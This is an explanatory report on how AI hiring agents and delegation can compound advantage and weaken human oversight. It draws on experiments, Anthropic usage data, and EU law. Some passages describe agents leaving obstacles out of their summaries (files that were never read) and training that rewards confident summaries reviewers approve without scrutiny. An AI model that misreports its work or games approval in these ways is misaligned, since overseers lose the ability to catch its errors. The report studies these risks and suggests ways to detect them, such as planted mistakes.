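A group can also fall behind while its own results improve. In *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, Bask and Bask (2015) distinguish changes in one person's position from changes in the gap between people, and point out that two people can both gain while the gap between them widens. An audit that checks only whether a group's hiring rate is rising would miss a widening gap between groups.

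### How early luck can fix the long-run result

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. After 100 draws, for example, 95 reds are as likely as 50.

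The share of red balls settles as the urn fills. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The final share therefore depends mostly on the early draws. After one red draw, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the permanent majority. After three reds in a row, the chance is about 94%.

The balls could instead be graduates of two equally good universities. Suppose a company starts with one graduate from each, and the agent picks each new hire from a university with a probability proportional to the number of its graduates already at the company. There is a 20% chance that one university will end up supplying more than 90% of the staff.

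Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck. With ten of each colour, the final share of red lies between 39% and 61% about two-thirds of the time. Luck similarly matters less when a company has hired widely before it lets an agent learn from its records.

Luck matters even more if the leader gets more than its proportional share. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After some point, every draw is then the same colour, and about 54% of the time every draw matches the first. A ranked list may behave more like this version, because a tiny lead is enough for first place and first place can bring a lot of extra attention.

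### Telling luck from merit

When the same universities supply the best hires every year, the record alone can't show whether their graduates are better or whether earlier successes made later ones more likely. *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) shows that the urn, where each success raises the chance of another, produces exactly the same statistics as a world with no feedback. In that world, each person has a fixed talent *p*, the chance of succeeding at each attempt, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For example, the chance of two successes in a row is 1/3 in the urn, and it is also 1/3 without feedback, where it equals the average of *p*².

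A general proof shows that for any model based on fixed talent, there is a model based on feedback that makes the same predictions over time. The reverse also holds, provided that the effect of talent can change over time. Collecting more years of the same records therefore doesn't help researchers tell the two explanations apart. They need an experiment, or a situation in which something close to chance separates the winners from the losers.

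*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment now known as Music Lab. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned the visitors who saw counts to eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts.

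In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people choosing independently. The same song also did well in some worlds and badly in others. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. The new layout made the counts more noticeable and gave the leading songs better positions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. An agent that sorts candidates by past success and displays their scores would combine the same two changes.

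Downloading a free song is a trivial decision, and a manager would presumably look harder at a job candidate. But Salganik and colleagues suspected that influence is stronger in real markets, where there are also marketing and reviews. A later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested what happens when the early information is wrong by showing participants the songs' popularity in reverse order. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversed order did not become real for the market as a whole.

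*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a case with much higher stakes, the careers of researchers. The main Dutch research funder offers early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. It ranks applicants by review score and funds all those above a cutoff and no others. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so which of them get a grant is close to chance.

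| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Were full professors by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After four years, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. After eight years, the gap was about €180,000. Applicants ranked next to each other elsewhere in the order showed no such gap. The grant also didn't produce a jump in publications or citations, so the winners' later success doesn't seem to come from a stronger publication record. They may have benefited from the prestige of the first grant, or from having more time to write the next proposal.

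Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers than the narrow winners applied for a mid-career grant. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. That would have closed roughly a third of the gap, though the losers who didn't apply might have succeeded less often than those who did.

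The size of the effect may be specific to the Dutch system, but *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern in the UK, where winners later brought in more research income but showed no other overall difference in academic output. Some concentration of funding may also be deserved. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, real differences in quality should produce some Matthew effect, but feedback can exaggerate them.

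Discouragement could also affect who applies when an AI agent does the screening. If people with unusual careers learn that a company's agent always rejects them, they may stop applying. The next pool would then contain fewer of them, even if the agent has learned nothing from the last round.

### When an agent learns from its own choices

An agent's selections become data for later ones if the company retrains it on past results or if it looks up earlier hires to judge new applicants. The records then partly reflect the agent's own behaviour.

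For example, suppose two police districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds one incident wherever it goes. A program sends each patrol to a district with a probability proportional to the number of incidents already recorded there. If each district starts with one recorded incident, this is exactly the Pólya urn. The records could easily reach 80 incidents in one district and 20 in the other, which would seem to justify sending most patrols to the first. Dividing each district's incidents by its number of patrols would show that the districts have the same amount of crime. The claimants in the UK visa case alleged a loop of this general kind.

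Using success rates instead of totals doesn't solve the problem in hiring, because the company sees results only for the people it hired. Suppose it has hired two graduates from each of 20 universities, and every graduate has a 70% chance of doing well. By bad luck alone, both hires from about two of the universities will do badly. If the agent stops shortlisting people from those two, it will never get the evidence that would correct its low estimates. It keeps shortlisting people from universities that had a lucky start, so their records drift back towards 70%, which corrects its overestimates.

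The manager's choices can mislead the agent as well. In the earlier example of the busy manager, the weaker applicant got an interview 36% of the time when listed first, and the stronger one, listed second, only 30%. An agent that learns from interview rates would treat this ranking as correct and repeat it, unless the company had sometimes shuffled the list to measure the effect of position.

All three examples are arithmetic. In a working system, the strength of such loops depends on how often the company updates the agent and what data it uses for the updates. An agent that runs on a fixed model and keeps no record of earlier rounds has no such loop of its own.

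### How people hand over more decisions

The best evidence on whether agents gain authority comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

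Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate is an imperfect measure of oversight. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. In its later study of expertise, Anthropic found that a typical prompt led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If new and long-standing users differed by as much, the rate of interruptions per action would be slightly lower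 for long-standing users (0.75%) than for new ones (1%). This is only a rough check, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the tool.

The comparison also doesn't show that individual users changed. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain.

Some delegation accumulates because people don't undo it. A user who clicks "don't ask again" makes one decision that covers many later actions. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of users had either done this for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. The share who had written their own approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but where it is the default, an agent can start with more freedom before the user has any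 experience with it, so its authority can grow without anyone trusting it more.

None of these figures shows cumulative advantage in the strict sense, which requires that delegating today causes people to delegate more tomorrow. This could happen if delegating leaves the manager less informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior isn't. Suppose a manager who used to screen applications herself is informed about half of her cases, and the agent about 90%. The agent then effectively decides 45% of them. If she gets out of practice and is informed about only a quarter, its share rises to about 68%, although the agent is no better than before.

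### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loss of skill is likely. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, people are left with the rare, difficult cases, but they lose the practice that kept up the skills those cases require.

People who use an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and spotting errors. They also lose track of what is going on because they watch the work instead of doing it. Beginners may be worse off, because they may never acquire these skills. Experienced developers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

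Mitchell and colleagues add a second feedback loop, which runs through the agent's training. Developers often use approvals and other signs of satisfaction to judge and improve their systems. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a careful one full of doubts. If training treats her approval as success, later versions will produce more such summaries, even if nobody intends it, and reviewing them will take even less thought.

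The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but their paper offers no measurement of it. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the evidence it collects varies in strength. Research on older automation supports the general concern. The evidence on language models includes developers' accounts of being bored and a preliminary study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a model's help. Neither measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year is worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

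In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. This only partly supports the argument, because it shows attention fading within a session, which a night's sleep might restore, whereas loss of skill would build up over months and persist after rest. To detect loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people at intervals, when they were rested and without the agent.

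One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for users to assess, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply shows that judging an agent's requests is harder than judging search results, but people may still be able to learn it.

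### Justified trust or fading attention

People may also be delegating more because the agents are reliable enough to justify it. In the earlier example, where a mistake costs $200 and asking the manager costs $5, asking her is worthwhile only while the agent errs more than 2.5% of the time. Once its error rate fell below that, a sensible manager would stop checking routine cases.

Some of Anthropic's data suggest that growing delegation reflects the agent's success more than users' carelessness. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the study of expertise, the people who knew most about a task got more work out of the agent per prompt and succeeded more often. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared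 with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. But these are a company's figures about its own product, and a model judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts.

The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more freedom than people gave them, but we would see the same pattern if people were simply getting used to letting the agent run.

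The question also can't be answered from how often a manager overrules her agent, because that rate depends on both how many mistakes the agent makes and how many of them she notices.

| | Agent's error rate | Share of errors she catches | Cases she overrules | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
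| Later, if her attention has faded | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

In both later cases she overrules the agent half as often as before, so her records look identical, even though six times as many errors get through in one case as in the other. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found the same difficulty with talent and luck. The remedy here is similar to theirs, which is to vary one of the two causes or measure it directly.

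Mitchell and colleagues recommend putting known mistakes into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices them. This measures the share of errors the reviewer catches. If 20 mistakes are planted, a manager who catches 80% would find about 16, and one who catches 40% would find about eight. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a manager who reliably notices a missing licence may still miss an unfair criterion. To estimate how many errors get through, a company could also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

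Justified trust should also fall when performance does. If a company's agent gets worse after an update and its managers keep approving at the same rate, habit is a better explanation than experience. The cleanest test of whether delegation itself causes people to lose skill would be to randomly assign some reviewers to a mode that lets the agent do more, then compare how well both groups do the work unaided several months later. Researchers could make a rougher comparison when a product's default settings change for some customers before others, if the two groups are otherwise similar.

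Trust is harder to justify in hiring, which has no equivalent of a failing test. If eight of the ten people on every list are well suited to the job, the manager has good reason to be pleased and to check less next time, but she would be just as pleased if the agent were rejecting the best applicant in every round.

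## What a reviewer at the last step can see and correct

A hiring manager can correct an agent's mistake only if she can see some sign of it. She sees a small part of the material the agent worked through, often in the agent's words. Instead of an application, she may get a paragraph about the applicant, a score of 7 and a list of suggested interview questions.

### Conclusions without the evidence behind them

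The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this problem "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The recipient can check whether the conclusions are consistent with each other, but mostly has to decide whether to trust the source. March and Simon added that people who summarise the evidence gain influence, because everyone after them treats the conclusions as facts.

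Organisations need some summarising, but a summary can remove doubts that a manager could have used. Suppose two applicants both score 7. One has a well-documented record and is certainly a 7, while the other has an unusual career and is equally likely to be a 4 or a 10. The manager already has a reliable 7 she could hire, and she has time for one more interview. Interviewing another reliable 7 gains her nothing. If she interviews the uncertain applicant, she hires a 10 half the time and otherwise falls back on the 7, for an average of 8.5. But she can't tell from the scores which applicant to interview, because they are the same.

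Summaries can also be slanted. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), the sociologist Andrew Pettigrew studied a British company that was buying a computer. The manager in charge of the technical staff was the link between his staff, the competing manufacturers and the board. He gave the board favourable information about the manufacturer he preferred and unfavourable information about those his subordinates preferred. The board chose the manager's preferred manufacturer.

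That manager had a motive, but an agent could have a similar effect without one, for example by describing familiar suppliers in detail and unfamiliar ones in a single line. This is an inference from one company. The directors in Pettigrew's case could have asked the technical staff, who disagreed with their manager, but a reviewer may have nobody else to ask if one agent does all the reading.

### Recruiters who feel in control

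For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters from eight industries about their use of generative AI. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions". But the team had Google's Gemini transcribe its conversations with hiring managers and pick out the themes, and then used AI to write the interview questions and scoring rubrics. He said the results needed little further work.

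Others relied on AI to process what candidates had said. One recruiter put AI summaries of his interviews into the files that hiring managers read. Full transcripts existed, but he said people very rarely looked at them. Another had an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and she moved those people on to interviews "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to.

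She has a point, since whoever writes an agent's instructions controls part of what it does. But instructions leave many choices open, and she could learn how the bot made those choices only by looking at some of the people it turned down.

The director also gave an example of how a mistake in an early step can go unnoticed. His team had scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had checked. The seventh item had nothing to do with the job, and the interviewers hadn't asked about it. The team noticed only after the rankings had come out wrong. Someone who reviewed only the total scores would probably have seen nothing odd.

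Not everyone deferred to AI. One recruiter said she didn't trust it at all for screening. In another case, ChatGPT's shortlist corrected a chief executive's judgment. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. She reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, and hired the applicant after a good performance on the assessments.

These interviews show how AI can shape a decision that a person regards as her own, but not how often this happens or whether it changed who got a job. If an experienced recruiter would have written much the same rubric herself, the AI's version had little influence in the sense used here. The researchers didn't compare these recruiters with others who worked without AI, and relied on participants' memories of what they had done. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. The sample is also unlikely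 to be typical, since the researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn and only 19 of them took part.

### Obstacles that an agent doesn't report

A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, an agent may run into an obstacle, such as a missing file, carry on with what it has, and not mention the problem in its summary.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applications are scanned documents that the hiring agent can't open. It ranks the other 960 and delivers its shortlist without mentioning the problem. There is a 56% chance that at least one of the 20 well-suited applicants was among the 40. The manager could read all ten files she receives in full and still not learn that 40 applications were never ranked.

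This kind of omission is easier to fix than most. The company could tell the agent to list every file it couldn't open, and use ordinary software to compare the number of applications received with the number the agent read. That comparison would show that 40 files were missing, but it wouldn't catch an application that the agent opened and misunderstood.

### How closely people follow recommendations

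An AI recommendation may change how a reviewer uses the evidence, even when she has all of it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the US, who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. In an earlier check by the researchers, people had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories about equally.

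Participants did the task once without advice and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves. Some were balanced, some moderately favoured one group, and some favoured it completely.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, they chose two White candidates 49% of the time, both without advice and with balanced advice. That figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group.

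The researchers based the moderate bias on preferences they had measured in three real language models. For well-paid jobs, advice with this bias favoured White candidates in 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%, so having a person make the choice removed none of the bias.

These are percentages of lists, not of people. Under completely biased advice, a White candidate's chance of selection rose from about 75% to 95%, while that of a candidate from the other group fell from about 75% to 55%. Under moderately biased advice, the chances were about 88% and 63%. The ratios of the lower chance to the higher were 0.58 and 0.71, and both fail the four-fifths rule.

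A reviewer would have struggled to see this in any single case because the candidates were equally good, which made every choice defensible. A manager filling one vacancy has only one list, and someone comparing lists would need about 35 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the moderate bias from coin tosses.

The candidates' equal qualifications also limit what the experiment can show. Participants lost nothing by following the AI's recommendation when candidates were tied, and people might resist more if it recommended someone worse. Participants did notice obvious weakness most of the time, picking the unqualified candidate in 15% of tasks, while random choice would have included him in 60%. However, the AI never recommended him, so its advice may have helped. The researchers treated the tasks in which participants picked him as failed attention checks and excluded them from the main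 results.

The participants were paid online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill. The researchers told them the study was about whether AI advice resembled human choices and made decisions more efficient, which may have encouraged them to use the advice. But distrusting the advice didn't fully protect participants from its influence. For well-paid jobs, those who rated it as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only the other group.

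### When the AI explains its advice

People may resist advice more when they know the field and have real proposals in front of them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this in 2024 with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. They chose 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a health equity competition, and 228 screeners decided which of them should go to outside reviewers. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, judges or other people connected with MIT Solve, and the rest were students.

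Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with the recommendation and a written explanation. All screeners could read the full proposal, so they could correct any mistake GPT-4 made. A timer on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes.

The screeners passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with AI recommendations and 57% when the recommendations came with explanations. The effect depended on GPT-4's reason for recommending rejection. Some criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, while others were matters of judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. The table gives the share of proposals that the screeners passed.

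| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Explanations made no significant difference when the criterion was factual, but they made people more likely to accept rejections based on judgement. Screeners working alone had disagreed with GPT-4 on those rejections roughly three-quarters of the time. An explanation is more text from the same model and needn't show how the model reached its verdict, though it may look like the evidence that uncertainty absorption removes.

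The number of proposals GPT-4 rejected also depended on a threshold. It failed any proposal to which it gave less than a 75% chance of meeting each criterion, and so passed 20 of the 48. Lane and colleagues describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. With a lower one, GPT-4 would have recommended passing more proposals, and the screeners would presumably have passed more too, while still believing they were judging each one on its merits.

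Following the advice was often sensible. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, and people working alone passed too many for that. Lane and colleagues also had judges rate all 48 proposals separately. When screeners worked alone, the proposals they passed scored 0.21 points higher on potential impact than the ones they failed. The gap was 0.36 points with recommendations and 0.29 with explanations, so the advice seems to have helped screeners tell good proposals from bad ones.

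Later analyses differ on how much harm the explanations did. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that people did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not explanations were included. They also reported that explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve quality further. Wright (2026) describes a newer, less favourable analysis in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. It found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not, because people accepted more of the AI's rejections of ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

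One hopeful finding in the original paper looks weak. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who engaged more deeply with a proposal, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual rejections when they had its explanation. But by the paper's own estimates, people who clicked more passed fewer of these proposals in every condition, and the explanation only weakened that tendency. Nobody assigned people to click more or less, so we also can't tell from the clicks what effect closer attention would have.

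### Reviewers who can search for themselves

The best evidence that people can improve on an AI's list comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters find candidates for employers in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them 100 suggested candidates at the start of each job. They can look through the suggestions and then run their own searches, or skip them. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

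Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these jobs over 27 months. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio below 1 means women were under-represented.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, without a recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
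| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| – of these, candidates contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Jobindex recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions contacted a more balanced group than its top choices, and the people they found in their own searches afterwards were more balanced still. If the suggestions left someone out, a recruiter could still find that person in the database, whereas the hiring manager can choose only from her ten files.

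The ratio was 0.85 when the recruiters looked at the suggestions and 0.81 when they didn't, but looking may not have made them fairer. The recruiters decided for each job whether to look, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start.

Suppose recruiters always achieve a ratio of 0.9 for office jobs and 0.7 for manual trades, whether or not they look at the suggestions. If office jobs made up 77% of the jobs where they looked and 57% of those where they didn't, the average ratios would be 0.85 and 0.81. Looking would appear to help even though it changed nothing. The real differences between occupations are much larger, with ratios of 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries.

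The AI's lists offer a rough check, because a recruiter's decision to look at a list couldn't change who was on it. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.70 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't look. The two groups of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, and the final gap was only 0.04, so most of the apparent benefit could come from the mix of jobs.

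The high ratio for later searches is also ambiguous. Recruiters may have looked for women because they saw an unbalanced list, or they may have already contacted the most suitable men from the suggestions, leaving fewer of those men to find. Jobindex could settle the main question by hiding the suggestions for a random selection of jobs.

A more balanced list isn't necessarily a better one, and Jobindex has no data on which candidates got the jobs. It does record how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them, and recruiters with more balanced lists did not get fewer positive responses. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the study covers one company in one country. Even so, the participants were professionals doing their normal work, which makes the study useful to weigh against experiments with online volunteers.

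### Outcomes that nobody observes

An organisation that waits to see how its agent's choices turn out can miss some of the agent's mistakes, because it sees outcomes only for the options that were selected. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper that discussed bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

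Suppose a hospital wants to hire every good nurse it can find. It receives 200 applications, its agent forwards 50, and the hospital hires all of them. A year later, 45 are doing well. The agent's record looks the same whether the 150 applicants it didn't forward included few good nurses or many.

| | Few good nurses rejected | Many good nurses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and doing well | 45 | 45 |
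| Hired and doing badly | 5 | 5 |
| Rejected, would have done well | 5 | 55 |
| Rejected, would have done badly | 145 | 95 |
| **Share of hires doing well** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Share of good nurses hired** | **90%** | **45%** |

The hospital can fill in only the rows about people it hired. It can report that 90% of the agent's choices were good, but it can't tell whether the agent found nearly all the good nurses or fewer than half.

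Judging the agent by this success rate can reward it for rejecting more good applicants. If the hospital raised the cut-off so that the agent forwarded only 20 people, perhaps 19 would do well. The success rate would rise to 95%, but the hospital would have 26 fewer good nurses.

If a careful final reviewer spots the five unsuitable nurses and turns them down, everyone the hospital hires does well, but the hospital still loses the same number of good nurses. Her corrections may even make the whole process look more reliable than it is.

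Bail cases offer a partial solution because some judges are more lenient than others. If courts assign cases roughly at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and how those people behave after release is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. This comparison isn't possible when an agent applies the same cut-off to every applicant.

The studies above avoided the problem in ways that an ordinary employer can't easily copy. Wilson and colleagues created equally qualified candidates. Lane and colleagues had judges rate every proposal, including those that the screeners rejected, although a rating is an opinion about a proposal, not a record of what it achieved. Jobindex does have this problem, because it trained its recommender on candidates' responses, which came only from people its recruiters had chosen to contact.

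### Errors a final review can and cannot catch

Whether the manager can correct an error depends on whether she has the evidence that would reveal it, and different errors need different evidence.

| What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An unqualified person is on the list | The person's application |
| A summary misreports an interview | The transcript |
| The scoring rubric contains an irrelevant item | The rubric and a clear idea of the job |
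| The agent couldn't open some files | The numbers of files received and read |
| The recommendations favour one group | Many lists and the pools they came from |
| The agent rejected a good applicant | The rejected application |

A manager with ten complete applications can catch unqualified people on the list, though she may not use the evidence she has. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw each dangerous command on their screens and still approved most of them. Transcripts, rubrics and file counts are easy to provide, and they let her catch several more kinds of error without reading the whole pool. She usually can't see a bias that runs across many lists, but someone who reviews the company's decisions together could find it.

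More careful review at the last step therefore helps only up to a point. Suppose an agent wrongly includes ten people and wrongly excludes ten others. A manager who catches 40% of the wrong inclusions leaves 16 errors. If she catches 80%, 12 remain, and if she catches them all, the ten wrong exclusions still remain. Like the four well-suited applicants missing from the shortlist of 50, these people can be recovered only if someone looks at what the agent rejected.

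## How law separates decisions from preparation

If one of the 950 applicants the hiring agent rejected wants to complain, it isn't obvious what she should complain about. The manager made the only formal decision and never considered her. The agent rejected her, but officially it was only preparing the manager's decision. Her chances depend on whether the law lets her challenge the agent's step.

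### Why duties attach to final decisions

Lawmakers often attach duties to the final decision because it is easy to find. One person makes it and can be held responsible for it. It has a date and usually comes with a letter, so the people affected know what happened and how long they have to appeal. If each of 1,000 job applicants could separately challenge the screening, the ranking and the timing, one vacancy could produce 3,000 disputes, many over steps that did not affect who got the job.

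Courts that review public bodies have long separated decisions from the steps that lead to them. In the United States, people can generally challenge only an agency's final action, but they can then raise mistakes that the agency made along the way. The EU's top court took a similar view in 1981, when IBM tried to stop a competition investigation by challenging the European Commission's formal statement of its case. The court called the statement a preparatory measure and said IBM could raise any defects later, if the Commission ruled against it.

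IBM could wait to challenge the final decision because it knew about the investigation and would receive that decision. An applicant whom the agent screens out may get no later decision to challenge, because the process ends for her at the screening.

By regulating final decisions, lawmakers also avoid having to regulate every tool. Even an alphabetical spreadsheet can influence who gets a job, so a law that covered every step with some influence would cover most office software. But a company can then move the real choice to an earlier step, where fewer duties apply. Courts and legislators in Europe and the United States have had to deal with this problem.

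### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A company therefore seems able to avoid the article by having a person make the final choice.

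The leading case began when a German lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

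In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument that SCHUFA's credit score only prepared the lender's decision, partly because accepting it would have left a gap in people's protection. OQ, the loan applicant, would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain a decision it hadn't made and the lender generally couldn't explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated.

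The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and its preamble uses the word broadly, giving recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusals of online credit as examples. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The German court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low, so the score also affected OQ significantly.

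When a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, the GDPR prohibits the scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even where a contract or consent permits the scoring, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Under the ruling, preparation counts as a decision only if someone shows that the later decider drew strongly on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 85 of them anyway because their incomes were too low. The score changed the outcome for only ten applicants, even though the refusal rate suggests strong reliance. The Court of Justice relied on how often refusal follows a low score, and didn't require evidence of how often the score changed the outcome. The test is therefore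 easier to meet, but it doesn't measure a step's influence.

The ruling seems to cover the hiring agent's screen, though this extends a ruling about credit to recruitment. Nobody below the cut-off gets the job, so the screen is tied even more closely to the outcome than low scores are to refused loans. It is less clear whether the ruling covers the ranking of the last ten. If the manager reads all ten files and often hires the person ranked seventh, she probably isn't drawing strongly on the order.

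The court's worry about a gap also applies less easily to an employer that builds and runs its own agent, because applicants can ask the employer for an explanation. But if a vendor supplies the agent and keeps its workings secret, the employer is in much the same position as OQ's lender.

In February 2025, in an Austrian case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced their result. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

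### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as keeping records and making human oversight possible, whether or not an applicant has complained.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, if they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, a system has to be intended for at least one of these purposes:

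- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents.

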